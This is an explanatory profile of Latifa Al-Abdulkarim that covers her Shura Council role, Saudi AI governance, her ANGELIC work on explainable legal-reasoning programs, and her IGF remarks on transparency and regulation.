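# Latifa Al-Abdulkarim on AI Ethics and Global AI Governance

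## Who is Latifa Al-Abdulkarim, and in what capacity does she speak?

Latifa Al-Abdulkarim (لطيفة العبدالكريم, also spelled AlAbdulkarim or Al-Abdulkareem) is a Saudi computer scientist who works in AI and law, a field in which researchers build programs to model legal reasoning. She is an assistant professor at King Saud University in Riyadh. Since October 2020 she has also sat on the Shura Council, an appointed assembly that reviews Saudi laws and government reports and advises the king. The UN Secretary-General named her to his High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (the Advisory Body), which he formed in October 2023 to propose how states might govern AI together.

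Her titles carry different kinds of authority, and conference programmes tend to print only one. For a session on AI ethics, the Internet Governance Forum's *Ms. Latifa Al-Abdulkarim* lists her as a member of "The Shura Council (Parliament) in Saudi Arabia". "Parliament" overstates the Council's status, since its members are not elected.

### Education and early career

The fullest account of her career is Saudipedia's *Latifa Mohammed al-Abdulkarim* (2023), an entry in an online encyclopedia run by the Saudi Ministry of Media. She earned a bachelor's degree in computer science at King Saud University in 2004 and did her postgraduate work at the University of Liverpool, where she completed a doctorate in 2017 on representing case law so that a program can construct arguments from it.

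Biographies disagree about which qualifications she earned in between. Saudipedia lists two Liverpool master's degrees, one in software engineering (2009) and one in artificial intelligence (2011). The Internet Governance Forum's speaker profile, *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim*, lists one master's, with distinction, on dialogues between autonomous software agents, and a postgraduate diploma in software engineering. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Latifa Al-Abdulkarim* also lists one master's and one diploma. Her CV in *السير الذاتية لأعضاء مجلس الشورى الذي صدر أمر ملكي بتكوين أعضائه*, published by the financial news site Argaam in 2020 with those of the other new Council members, lists only one master's degree, in computer science and AI. A British postgraduate diploma usually covers the taught part of a master's without the dissertation, so the 2009 award was probably the diploma.

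She worked as a researcher at Weightmans, a law firm in Liverpool, in 2016 and 2017 while finishing her doctorate. She had been a lecturer at King Saud University, which made her an assistant professor in 2017, and she kept a visiting post at Liverpool. She advised the Ministry of Communications and Information Technology on AI in 2018 and 2019.

The Internet Governance Forum's profile describes that advisory job in grander terms. It says that as an adviser to the government she was "leading the national strategic direction of AI and AI governance", and adds contributions to the G20's AI policy and to work at the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union. None of these biographies names a document that she wrote in the post. The claim is also limited by timing, because most or all of her time at the ministry came before the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), the agency that now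 runs national AI strategy, existed. The Saudi daily Okaz dates the government's decision to create SDAIA to 29/12/1440 in the Islamic calendar, which was 30 August 2019.

### What the Shura Council is

The king chooses all the Council's members. There are 151, including the speaker, according to the Inter-Parliamentary Union, the world organisation of national parliaments. Under amendments described in Al Arabiya's *Breakthrough in Saudi Arabia women allowed in parliament* (2013), he must choose scholars, experts and specialists, and at least a fifth of the members must be women. A term lasts four Islamic years, a few weeks less than four solar years. The Council forms its own specialised committees of at least five members and is supposed to consider members' expertise when filling them. A computer scientist with a doctorate in AI and law is the sort of appointee these rules are meant to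 bring in.

Fahd al-Tukhaifi, who chairs the Council's finance and economy committee, told Okaz that the Council studies draft laws and reviews the annual reports of government bodies. He called the yearly royal address the supreme guiding document for that work. A steering committee made up of the Council's leadership and committee chairs sends items to the floor. Okaz reported that the steering committee forwarded 29 items at one sitting in the Council's 2025–26 year, including university reports, draft laws and cooperation agreements.

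A specialised committee of the Shura Council examines a draft law and reports on it, the full Council debates and votes, and the speaker submits the result to the king. The Council of Ministers considers the same draft. If the two bodies agree and the king approves, he issues the law by royal decree. If they differ, the draft goes back to the Shura Council to reconsider, and the king then decides as he sees fit. Since 2003 the Shura Council has also been able to propose new laws or amendments on its own initiative, but the king still makes the final decision. About Her's *Hanan Al Ahmadi*, a profile of the Council's assistant speaker, says that the Council lays groundwork and suggests directions, while power over the laws rests with the king.

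A member can shape the wording of a bill, question an agency's report and persuade colleagues to adopt a recommendation, but even with every colleague's support she cannot enact a law or stop one that the king wants.

### Her record as a member

The royal order that first appointed her to the Shoura Council is dated 1/3/1442 AH (18 October 2020). Saudipedia gives 20 October, most likely the day the term began. She was reappointed in 2024. *Shoura Council welcomes 19 new female members* (Bnjabi, 2024) lists "Dr. Latifa Al-Abdul Karim" among the women returning for a second or third term. Thirty of the 150 members were women, 19 of them new. According to *King Salman reconstitutes Shoura Council and Council of Senior Scholars* (Saudi Gazette, 2024), the new term began on 6 September 2024, which means it would run until the middle of 2028.

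In her first term she served on the Transport, Communications and Information Technology Committee. It is unclear whether she still does. The Council reshuffled its committees in mid-2026. Okaz reported that the Council chose four women as chairs, for human resources, education, media and health, and she was not among them.

Her committee work is harder to establish. In a speaker's biography, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East writes that she "leads the drafting and review of regulations on data and emerging technologies", but it cites no law, amendment or recommendation, and the other biographies don't name a bill either. The claim may well be true of committee work that newspapers don't report.

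Okaz reported that the Council, at a session in its 2025–26 year, adopted a resolution asking SDAIA to develop the market for data and AI and to issue licences faster. In the same resolution, the Council asked for a mechanism to detect and combat unlawful uses of AI, especially deepfakes and digital disinformation. The resolution was the Council's, and there is no evidence that Al-Abdulkarim proposed it, although the subject is close to her expertise.

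### The parliamentary track in Riyadh

Her best-documented work as a Council member involved the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), which Riyadh hosted in December 2024. The IGF is the UN's annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society on internet policy. It includes a parliamentary track, in which legislators from many countries hold their own sessions and agree on recommendations. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the IGF Secretariat and the Shura Council organised the track in Riyadh.

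Digital Watch's *[Parliamentary Session Closing] Closing remarks* (2024) has the transcript of the last working session, on 17 December. Celine Bal of the IGF Secretariat thanked the Shura Council and "Latifa and also Abdulrahman" for the year's collaboration. A Saudi delegate said the partners had worked on the track together for more than six months. Al-Abdulkarim opened the second day's session on how private companies develop large AI systems, according to the transcript in the Internet Governance Forum's *Researching at the frontier* (2024).

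Andy Richardson of the Inter-Parliamentary Union presented the draft recommendations. Those for parliaments fell into three groups:

- Take part in global processes on digital policy, including the IGF itself, the talks on AI governance and the UN's twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society.
- Work with neighbouring parliaments to settle common priorities and, where it helps, to harmonise legislation.
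- Open up parliament's own procedures, so that legislators hear from young people, engineers, academics, civil society and companies before they write digital laws.

Further recommendations to the UN were that the General Assembly recognise parliaments' role in internet governance and that the IGF give parliaments a formal place in its processes. Richardson picked out two themes from the two days, legislators' need for training and AI. He said that what parliaments should do about AI, and how, was an open question.

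Delegates then asked for additions. One wanted the text to call for a human rights approach. A Cuban member proposed a map of what each parliament needs to learn and what it could teach. Others wanted the organisers to collect the scattered training material in one place, and to send the outcome to the speakers of parliaments worldwide under the same signatures as the invitations, including the Shura Council's.

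Richardson said the draft came from notes on what delegates had said, so the recommendations are collective. Al-Abdulkarim helped bring the legislators together and ran part of the discussion. That took diplomatic and organisational skill, but it does not show which recommendations she favours.

### The Saudi rules on data and AI

SDAIA is the main actor in Saudi AI policy. Its vice-president, Sami Muqeem, told Okaz that the state created the agency as the national reference for everything in the field, including regulation. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also prime minister, chairs its board. This affects the Council's leverage, because when members send SDAIA a recommendation, it goes to an agency chaired by the head of government, who has also delivered, on the king's behalf, the royal address that guides their work.

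SDAIA's national AI ethics principles cover fairness, privacy and security, humanity, social and environmental benefit, reliability and safety, transparency and explainability, and accountability. They sort AI systems by risk, from little or none up to unacceptable. Adoption is voluntary, but organisations that register with SDAIA can earn a badge showing how far they have put the principles into practice, so the incentive is reputation. SDAIA has also issued advisory guidelines on generative AI, with separate versions for government staff and the public, and on deepfakes. The Council's request for a way to detect and combat deepfakes suggests that its members thought advice was not enough.

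The agency consults on its texts. *Engaging with the public* (2024), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, described consultations that spring on AI ethics, data sharing and changes to the data protection law, as well as a draft policy on data sovereignty that was open for comment until 9 April.

The hard law is the Personal Data Protection Law, which the king issued by Royal Decree M/19 in September 2021 and which SDAIA supervises. Organisations that break it can be fined up to five million riyals, about 1.3 million US dollars. Sector regulators also cite it. In a December 2024 circular, the Insurance Authority (2024) told every licensed firm to comply with the law and its implementing regulations. It is a data protection law rather than an AI law, so it applies to AI systems that handle personal data but does little to regulate one that misjudges a loan or misroutes a ship without using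 such data.

The rules on that wider question looked unsettled in late 2026, even though the government had designated 2026 the Year of Artificial Intelligence. In October, Hussain (2026) wrote about AI in transport and logistics in *Saudi Arabia's AI ambitions put human oversight in focus*, and still considered it an open question how the kingdom should arrange authority and accountability for automated decisions.

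The government presents the same record as leadership. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, SDAIA's president, Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, said that Saudi Arabia had published 65 AI policies on the OECD's observatory, third behind the United States and Britain. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia leads AI governance on global stage* (2025) reports that he also pointed to the Riyadh Charter for AI Ethics in the Islamic World, launched in September 2024, and to a Riyadh centre for AI research and ethics under UNESCO's auspices. The count measures how much the government has published, and most of the Saudi texts described here are not binding. The speech is SDAIA's account of the kingdom and is not evidence of what Al-Abdulkarim thinks.

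### The human rights objections

Human rights organisations criticise Saudi digital governance mainly over speech. Saudi courts have used the cybercrime law of 2007 and the counter-terrorism law of 2017 to imprison people for what they post online. Two cases became emblematic. In 2022 an appeal court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student at the University of Leeds, to 34 years over her tweets. Later rulings cut the term, and she left prison in early 2025. In 2023 a court sentenced Mohammed al-Ghamdi, a retired teacher, to death over posts and videos that few people saw. On appeal he received 30 years instead.

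The choice of Riyadh to host the IGF intensified the argument. Amnesty International and other groups called on the Saudi authorities to free people held for online expression before the forum opened. They argued that a country where a post can bring decades in prison was a poor place for an event that depends on civil society speaking freely about the internet. The objection applies directly to the parliamentary track, because its recommendations urge legislators to listen to civil society.

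The crown prince gave the most direct official reply before the forum, in a Fox News interview in September 2023. Asked about the teacher's death sentence, he confirmed it and said that he was ashamed of it, that he was trying to change the bad laws behind it, and that he could not tell a judge to ignore them. The courts handed down the 30-year sentence a year later. In Paris, Al-Ghamdi, the SDAIA president (no relation to the case), argued that good AI governance gives civil society and under-represented communities a part in decisions, but this principle does not answer the complaint about prisoners.

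Some of the visiting legislators were still impressed. At the closing session, one told the Saudi hosts that they had "shattered a few stereotypes" and that he and his colleagues would like to come back.

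## What did her research show about programs that explain legal decisions?

Al-Abdulkarim's research is about programs that decide a legal case and give reasons a lawyer would recognise. A program can reach the right outcome on grounds that no court would accept, so a correct prediction is not enough. *Noise induced hearing loss* (Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson, Bench-Capon and colleagues, 2019) discusses a 2016 model that predicted, with 79% accuracy, whether the European Court of Human Rights would find a violation. The model's designers listed the words behind its predictions, and one list of words pointing to a violation included "court", "January" and "September".

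Even a highly accurate program can have this problem. In 1993 Bench-Capon trained a neural network on case data in which 12 of 64 features mattered. The network classified more than 98% of the cases correctly while ignoring four of those 12 features.

People also need to know the reasons for a decision so they can challenge it. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, point to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority used an opaque model to look for fraud. The model was twice as likely to flag people with dual nationality, and the authority told families to repay money based on its output.

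### Factors and abstract dialectical frameworks

Researchers in AI and law had long described cases as sets of factors, which are recurring patterns of fact that each favour one side. The best-known list of factors belongs to CATO, a program that Vincent Aleven built in the 1990s to teach law students to argue from precedent. Its 26 factors cover US trade-secrets law, under which a company can sue a rival for misusing confidential know-how. For example, security measures (F6) help the plaintiff, while disclosure in negotiations (F1) helps the defendant. The rationale for F1, as *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) puts it, is that the plaintiff "gave his property away".

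CATO arranges these factors in a hierarchy, with concrete factors at the bottom, more abstract ones above them and legal issues at the top. The links show whether a lower factor counts for or against a higher one, but not how to resolve conflicts between lower factors.

An abstract dialectical framework (ADF), which the computer scientists Brewka and Woltran introduced in 2010, adds the missing rule. Formally it has three parts, S, L and C:

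- S is a set of statements.
- L is a set of links between statements, each showing that one depends on another.
- C contains an acceptance condition for every statement s. This is a function from the subsets of par(s) to {true, false}, where par(s) means the statements on which s depends.

The condition for s therefore determines the verdict on s for every possible combination of verdicts on the statements below it. In the older frameworks that ADFs generalise, the only kind of link was an attack. ADFs also allow support, and a legal model needs both because factors can count for or against a claim.

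### From case law to a program

Al-Abdulkarim, Atkinson and Bench-Capon first set out the method in *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* (2016), an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Katie Atkinson and Trevor Bench-Capon supervised her doctorate at Liverpool. The method later took the name ANGELIC, for "ADF for kNowledGe Encapsulation of Legal Information from Cases". It has six steps:

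1. Analyse the decisions in an area of settled law and list the factors.
2. Arrange the issues and factors in a hierarchy.
3. Write an acceptance condition for each statement above the bottom level, as a series of tests in order of priority with a default at the end.
4. Turn each test into a clause of a program in Prolog, a programming language based on logical rules.
5. Run the program on decided cases and compare its results with what the courts held.
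6. Where they differ, reread the judgment and correct either the rules or the description of the case.

The order of the tests encodes much of the law. To decide whether a defendant had notice that information was confidential, the program first checks whether the plaintiff waived confidentiality. If so, it rejects the statement that the defendant had notice. Next, it accepts the statement if the defendant knew the information was confidential or used restricted materials. It checks whether a confidentiality agreement was too vague only after these tests, because a vague agreement makes no difference if the defendant knew anyway.

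Each statement depends only on those directly below it, so a lawyer can check one rule at a time. Because the hierarchies contain no loops, a given set of factors always produces exactly one result.

### A worked example

Sierracin made aircraft windows for Boeing to Boeing's design. Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023) recount in *ANGELIC II* that when Boeing ended the contract, Sierracin kept making the windows for the spare-parts market, and Boeing sued.

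The 2016 program receives this case as seven factors. Five favour Boeing: Sierracin had agreed not to disclose the information (F4), used restricted materials (F14) and knew the information was confidential (F21), while Boeing took security measures (F6) and restricted what outsiders could disclose (F12). The other two favour Sierracin: Boeing had disclosed information in negotiations (F1) and to outsiders (F10).

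The table follows the main statements from the bottom up. The last column applies the same published rules with one fact changed, so that a competitor could work out the design by examining a window (F16).

| Statement | Rule that matters here | Actual case | With F16 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information available elsewhere | Yes if reverse-engineerable or obtainable elsewhere | No | **Yes** |
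| Information known or available | Yes if either holds | No | **Yes** |
| Information valuable | Yes by default, unless known or available | Yes | **No** |
| Efforts to keep it secret | Yes if there were security measures | Yes | Yes |
| Information is a trade secret | Needs both value and secrecy | Yes | **No** |
| Information misappropriated | Yes if the defendant used improper means | Yes | Yes |
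| Trade secret misappropriated | Needs a trade secret and misappropriation | Yes: Boeing wins | **No: Sierracin wins** |

The new fact reverses the value of "available elsewhere", which changes the outcome through one branch. Sierracin's conduct is as bad as before, but there is no longer a trade secret that it could have taken.

That result looks harsh, and the same rule caused most of the program's early mistakes. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues therefore proposed changing the rule so that reverse engineering would no longer make information "available elsewhere" if the product was unique or the defendant had used restricted materials. Sierracin had used restricted materials, so under the corrected rule the first flip doesn't happen and Boeing wins again.

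For the actual case, the program prints a line for each statement, such as "questionable means were used", and puts "accepted that" before conclusions it reached by default. In the paper, these lines are rewritten by hand as a short judgment that Boeing had a trade secret because it restricted disclosure, had a non-disclosure agreement and took other security measures, and that Sierracin misappropriated the secret by using restricted materials. This is close to how a judge might summarise the case, but the paper acknowledges that the judgment omits the defendant's arguments, the facts behind each factor and the precedents. The rewriting also introduced a mistake by calling the information unique, which is not among the seven factors for Boeing.

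### How accurate were the programs?

The paper tests the method in three areas of law: trade secrets, disputes over who owns a hunted animal (or, in one modern case, a valuable baseball), and the "automobile exception", which lets US police search a vehicle without a warrant.

| Area of law | Cases | Correct at first | Correct after changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | 32 | 25 (78%) | 29 (91%), then 31 (97%) |
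| Wild animals | 5 | 5 | No changes needed |
| Automobile exception | 10 | 9 | No later score |

The plaintiff had won all seven of the trade secrets cases that the program first got wrong. The two exceptions for reverse engineering fixed four of these errors. Changes aimed at two individual cases brought the number of correct outcomes to 31.

The program got only one vehicle search case wrong, *California v. Acevedo* (1991), because it applied a rule from the Supreme Court's earlier decisions that the Court rejected in *Acevedo*. No version of the program that did not account for dates could decide both *Acevedo* and the earlier cases correctly.

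The paper cites a 2003 evaluation of older systems on trade-secrets cases. Issue-Based Prediction (IBP), which added a logical model of the statute to CATO's factors, scored 91.4%. A simple machine-learning method scored 86.5%, CATO 77.8%, and CATO's predecessor HYPO 68.3%. The first ANGELIC program did about as well as CATO, whose analysis it had borrowed, and the corrected program did about as well as IBP. The comparison is rough because the 2003 evaluation used 186 cases, most of which were not publicly available. HYPO also got only nine cases wrong, and its low score comes mainly from abstaining in 50 others, while ANGELIC programs always give a decision. On the 32 cases used to test the ANGELIC programs, an earlier Liverpool system called AGATHA typically got between 27 and 30 right.

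The final trade-secrets score almost certainly overstates how well the program would do on new cases, because Al-Abdulkarim and her co-authors corrected its failures and then counted the same cases again. They acknowledge in *A Methodology for Designing Systems to Reason with Legal Cases* that choosing between corrections would require a larger set of test cases, to guard against over-fitting (tailoring rules to the quirks of the examples). The last two gains are the weakest evidence, since each came from an edit made for a single case. They show that one more such edit, removing one factor and adding another, would fix the only remaining failure.

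Even the first score was not fully blind, because the authors built in the assumptions that the information was valuable and that the defendant had used it. They did this because many of the case descriptions did not cover these points. Since plaintiffs won 22 of the 32 cases, a program that always found for the plaintiff would have scored 69%.

Still, the purpose was to write down the law, and the corrections have better support there because they came from reading the judgments. In one case, the court held that a secret was not "readily ascertainable" when over 2,000 hours of work had failed to produce a fully working copy. The corrected rules may well describe trade-secrets law better than the originals, but testing how well they predict outcomes would take new cases. *Monotonicity and Noise-Tolerance in Case-Based Reasoning with Abstract Argumentation* (Paulino-Passos and Toni, 2021)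 doesn't provide that test, because it uses the same 32 public cases for a different method.

Al-Abdulkarim's doctoral thesis, *Representation Of Case Law For Argumentative Reasoning* (2017), covers the same three areas and claims "a high degree of accuracy in multiple domains". Short biographies repeat the phrase and sometimes add that ANGELIC predicts the opinions of the US Supreme Court. Only the ten vehicle-search cases come from that court, and the program produces an outcome with reasons, which is much less than an opinion. "High" is a fair description of the accuracy for the two smaller sets of cases and for the corrected trade-secrets program, but not for that program's first version.

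In another part of the thesis, she models Supreme Court oral hearings as a series of moves in which the participants assert or modify issues, factors and facts. The moves produce a tree of argument components for each participant, and an ADF can then help decide which components to accept. She illustrates the model with two vehicle-search cases, which are too few to measure its accuracy.

### The hearing-loss application at Weightmans

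The law firm Weightmans worked with the Liverpool researchers to test the method in practice. The firm defends employers and their insurers against claims that noise at work damaged someone's hearing. It received about 5,000 such cases a year, and in more than half of them the employer was not legally liable. Claimants who received damages got about £3,700 on average. The firm wanted case handlers to spot every plausible defence quickly and consistently, and to settle valid claims, so a prediction alone would have been useless to them.

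The researchers built the model from interviews with the firm's specialists, a 35-page guide and an 18-question checklist for staff. The model had three issues, 20 intermediate statements and 14 base-level factors. One intermediate statement was that the employer had breached its duty. Any one of six failures, such as doing no risk assessment or taking no measures to reduce noise, was enough to establish this. Otherwise, the model assumed no breach. Lawyers reviewed the model and then the program. Their corrections added base-level factors and adjusted conditions, but did not change the main issues or intermediate concepts.

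The team kept the firm's example cases out of the first draft, then used them to check that the model could reproduce their arguments. That is a better safeguard than the trade-secrets study had, although *Noise induced hearing loss* gives no accuracy score. The program was a prototype that the firm had not put into use. Weightmans later commissioned models for manual-handling injuries and occupiers' liability, according to Atkinson and Bench-Capon, and the developers could reuse the part of the hearing-loss model on time limits.

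### Who decides which factors are present?

Building a model by hand takes experts' time, and they must start again for each new area of law. A harder problem is that a person must decide which factors a case contains before the program can run. The 2016 description of *Boeing* includes disclosure to outsiders as a factor, but Atkinson and Bench-Capon later used the case to show how debatable that is. The factor applies if a supplier is seen as similar to a customer, but not if it is seen as similar to a subcontractor. The choice doesn't change the result in *Boeing*, but it could in a closer case.

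Al-Abdulkarim worked on this gap with Atkinson and Bench-Capon. Their paper *ANGELIC Secrets* moved from factors that are either present or absent towards the underlying facts. *ANGELIC II*, which she did not co-write, gives users a list of questions and derives the factors from their answers. It also records the statute or precedent behind each acceptance condition.

Other researchers have tried to automate the step. Mumford, Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2023), in *Combining a Legal Knowledge Model with Machine Learning*, trained language models to assign factors to human rights cases. The same three researchers argue in *Explaining Factor Ascription* that an explanation must also cover why a factor was held to be present. Otherwise, the assignment of factors remains opaque.

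Newer language models can do much of this reading. In *Automated Mapping of Legal Criteria to the Texts of Adjudicatory Decisions*, the researchers asked models whether the decision-maker in each of 50 US veterans' disability appeals had found each legal criterion satisfied, and why. The best model achieved an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 means no missed and no false findings. But in these decisions someone had already applied the criteria, while a Weightmans case handler starts from a file of raw evidence.

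*Argumentative Reasoning with Language Models on Non-factorized Case Bases* (Fungwacharakorn, Zin and colleagues, 2025), which cites Al-Abdulkarim's thesis, uses a language model to extract the factors from past cases and a symbolic argumentation program to decide the new case. Nobody has to label the past cases by hand, but someone must still supply the factors of the new one. The researchers tested this hybrid on invented credit-card applications with ten possible factors, and scored each answer by whether it matched what the symbolic method would give with perfect factors. When the new application had all ten factors, the hybrid using GPT-4o matched at least 96% of the time, compared with at most 80% for the same model given a single prompt. With six factors, the hybrid matched 24% to 46% of the time, and the single prompt did better.

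The strong result is less impressive than it looks, because the models could not make their usual error. They tended to treat too many past cases as relevant, but when a new case has all ten factors, every past case is relevant. Even for relevant cases, the models extracted factors with only about 80% accuracy. Both models in the study are now old, and current ones might do better.

A language model could also write the whole argument without a hand-built model. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025) built an automated check for such arguments. It looks for factors in the argument that are missing from the case materials, measures how well the language model uses the factors it has, and tests whether it declines to argue when it has no basis. An ANGELIC program cannot invent a base-level factor, since it works only from those a person enters, but by the check's standard the "unique" information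 in the hand-edited *Boeing* judgment would count as a hallucination. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) examines whether CATO's 26 factors are detectable in the internal activity of language models.

Real citations don't guarantee a sound argument either. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal claim is reliable only if the authority cited for it supports it for the right jurisdiction, date and kind of proceeding. A model that records the source of every rule makes this easier to check, but a lawyer still has to read the source and judge whether it supports the rule.

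## What does she hold about AI ethics, regulation and education?

Al-Abdulkarim's legal programs can explain their decisions because people wrote every rule in them. Most AI systems contain no such rules, and at the IGF she has discussed what the makers of these systems should disclose and how legislators should control the systems. She argued her own position most fully as a panellist at the 2023 forum in Kyoto. In Riyadh a year later, she moderated two sessions and gave her opinions in brief comments between other people's answers.

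### Transparency, explainability and trust

The first Riyadh session, on 16 December 2024, was about how to define and apply transparency and explainability (transcript in Digital Watch's *High-Level Session 3*, 2024). Doreen Bogdan-Martin, who heads the International Telecommunication Union (the UN agency that sets telecommunications standards), said that transparency concerns how people design, train and deploy a system, while explainability concerns how and why it produces a particular outcome. Amal El Fallah Seghrouchni, Morocco's minister of digital transition, made much the same distinction. She said that if a court or hospital uses AI to score people, someone has to be able to justify the score.

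Al-Abdulkarim said that transparency should cover the whole life cycle of a system, while explainability means "reasoning and justifying the outcome". She was partly restating the panel, but she clearly accepted the distinction. It is useful because a bank could publish full details of how it trained a lending model and still be unable to tell an applicant why the model rejected her. It could also give applicants accurate reasons while keeping the training data secret.

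She added her own call for studies to find the right metrics "for each context or application". People use explanations for different purposes. A case handler at Weightmans needs every plausible defence, so a tester could count the defences that the program misses. Someone refused a loan needs to know whether the bank relied on a mistake, so a tester could plant errors in applicants' files and see how many the explanation helps people find. But results from the two fields would not be comparable, which would make it harder for a legislator to set one standard for both. Neither she nor the panellists proposed a metric.

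She also wanted "scientific consensus" on definitions, so that countries at least mean the same thing by the same words. She was replying to Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI strategy and had asked for a broader consensus among policymakers, industry, academics and civil society. The difference matters because scientists can settle how to measure whether a person has understood an explanation, but how much explanation a bank owes a borrower it has refused is a political and legal question.

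She said that explaining outcomes still raised a problem of trust because "We don't want to provide too detailed answer", and added that "that will increase the trust maybe for the end users". It is unclear from the transcript what the quoted "that" refers to. She may have meant that people trust a system more when its explanations are short, or that long explanations make people trust it too much.

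On either reading, more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. A good explanation should help people accept correct answers and reject wrong ones, and a survey that measures only users' confidence can't show whether it does. Brevity can also hide errors. Someone who read only the hand-edited *Boeing* judgment couldn't catch its mistake about unique information.

Language models add a difficulty that she did not raise. An ANGELIC program prints the steps by which it reached its result. When a language model has to explain its answer, it generates more text, which may be a sensible justification that played no part in producing the answer. One check is to change a detail of the question that shifts the answer, then see whether the explanation mentions that detail. If it doesn't, the explanation may still satisfy her definition, since it justifies the outcome, but the person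 affected can't learn from it what to challenge.

At the start of the session, she asked the room whether the Turing test is still valid or whether AI needs a new version that tests for trustworthiness. In Alan Turing's original 1950 proposal, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Nobody on the panel took up the question, and she did not return to it.

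The old test is a poor model for a test of trustworthiness, because a machine passes it by seeming to be something it isn't. A test of trustworthiness would need examiners who already know the right answers and look for failures in unusual cases. It would also be hard to reconcile with her point about metrics, since a single pass mark for "trustworthy AI" would mean very little if medical and legal systems need different measures.

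Much of the hour was about what AI could do for development. Al-Abdulkarim asked Bogdan-Martin how transparent and explainable systems could help with the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Bogdan-Martin answered that only 17% of the targets were on track and that investment in digital technology and AI could speed up progress by about 70%, but she didn't address explainability. Li Junhua, the UN under-secretary-general for economic and social affairs, had said earlier that officials who understand an algorithm can explain its decisions to the public.

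El Fallah Seghrouchni explained the technical obstacle most plainly. Large models can have billions of parameters, which change as the model learns, and people cannot follow more than a few correlations at a time. Gong suggested building models that use recorded knowledge, such as decision trees, as well as data. This is close to Al-Abdulkarim's own research, in which experts write down the law before the program runs. She did not mention that research in her reply, but called in general terms for more technical work on responsible AI, including ways to protect privacy.

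### Flexible rules and sandboxes

In Kyoto she spoke as a legislator, alongside Sumana Shrestha of Nepal's parliament and Brando Benifei of the European Parliament, who was working on the EU's AI Act. According to the captions published by the Internet Governance Forum (2023), she said she strongly believed that governments should not regulate technology with their "legacy" methods, and that "We can't have a rigid regulation". In her view, regulators who stay in their offices and write down ideals don't know what happens in practice.

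Her alternative has two tracks that run at the same time. In the long-term track, parliament drafts a law. She said Saudi Arabia had spent almost ten years on its data protection law, and she urged every parliament that had not started on a draft to start that day, because nobody can know when they will need the law. In the short-term track, the government monitors whether organisations follow existing principles and policies on data and cybersecurity. It also runs regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out a product under a regulator's supervision, often with some rules relaxed, and what officials learn there goes into the draft. She also wanted "policy labs" inside innovation centres, where officials could watch new uses of AI develop.

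This is a reasonable response to software changing faster than law, and it demands more than the usual call for flexibility because parliament must start work on a binding text. Its weakness is that if the law takes a decade, people will depend until then on monitoring, principles that may be voluntary, and whatever older laws apply.

Her fellow panellists raised two further problems. Benifei agreed that legislators need close contact with the people who build technology, but warned that this brings vested interests and imbalances of power, so legislators must keep enough autonomy. The warning applies to sandboxes, where a regulator may learn most of what it knows from the companies it supervises. Shrestha doubted whether a country like Nepal could monitor very large technology companies. Al-Abdulkarim did not answer Benifei's point. On capacity, she suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary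 Union give developing countries access to other states' policies and standards.

Speakers at the Kyoto meeting also disagreed somewhat about where regulation should begin. Al-Abdulkarim told legislators to ask which technology they need to regulate, how and why. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, had told the meeting to concentrate on outcomes rather than particular technologies, and Benifei said lawmakers should normally regulate uses. Al-Abdulkarim's later call for metrics in each application is closer to their view than her advice in Kyoto was.

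Benifei also said soft frameworks that governments can adjust are fine for many purposes, but solid legislation is needed to stop EU countries from each writing their own rules and fragmenting the single market. How flexible a rule should be depends on its purpose, which Al-Abdulkarim's general argument against rigid regulation doesn't address.

### Principles or risks, amendments or an act?

The second Riyadh session, on the following day, brought members of parliament together with three people from the private sector. Basma Ammari, a public policy director at Meta, had recommended both a principles-based approach and regulating "in a risk-based manner". Al-Abdulkarim asked her to choose whether legislators should follow the EU's AI Act, whose rules get stricter as the risk of a use rises, or state general principles.

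Ammari chose principles, developed in partnership with industry, over risk-based rules, but added that the two "go hand in hand". Al-Abdulkarim said that risk-based rules would be very detailed and that regulators had long argued over the choice. She takes no side in the captions from the Internet Governance Forum.

Ammari was right that general principles and risk-based rules can be combined. A principle states what to protect, a risk category sets how strictly to protect it, and SDAIA's ethics principles already use both. The main dispute is over who decides what counts as compliance. General principles leave much of that decision to companies, so it isn't surprising that a company like Meta prefers them. Detailed risk rules give officials more control, but the details go out of date.

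She also asked whether parliaments should amend existing laws or pass a single AI act. Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist at the technology company Wipro, told legislators not to rush into regulating AI. Laws on privacy, consumer protection, discrimination and liability already apply to it, she said, and the EU's AI Act adds little beyond a duty to show due diligence before a product goes on sale.

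Al-Abdulkarim compared three approaches to regulating AI. The EU has one act. In her account, China began with separate laws and was trying to merge them, while Canada was amending its existing laws. The Canadian example is doubtful, because the bill then before its parliament would have created a separate Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. She said she did not know whether every country would end up with a single combined law.

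Delegates described the same dilemma in their own countries. An Egyptian member said her country's minister favoured an act, while the industry preferred a looser framework because amending an act takes very long. She thought good data laws would be almost enough. A Cuban delegate was more worried about enforcement, because her country already had plenty of legislation on technology. Another member asked how a legislator could check an algorithm for discrimination when companies guard their algorithms so closely.

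Bartoletti called the AI Act a good but imperfect step. She said countries should first decide which risks they want to prevent, and she cared less about whether they then write new laws or update old ones. She had no ready method for dealing with hidden algorithms, and said governments should fund research into how to inspect and monitor them.

Al-Abdulkarim did not endorse either route. She came closest at the first session, when she called for support for the AI Act because it was "now used as a sandbox" for monitoring and amending rules. That description is inaccurate, because the Act is binding law that had entered into force four months earlier. It does require EU member states to set up sandboxes, which may be what she meant. Her call in Kyoto to start drafting shows that she expects new legislation, but it does not commit her to one comprehensive act.

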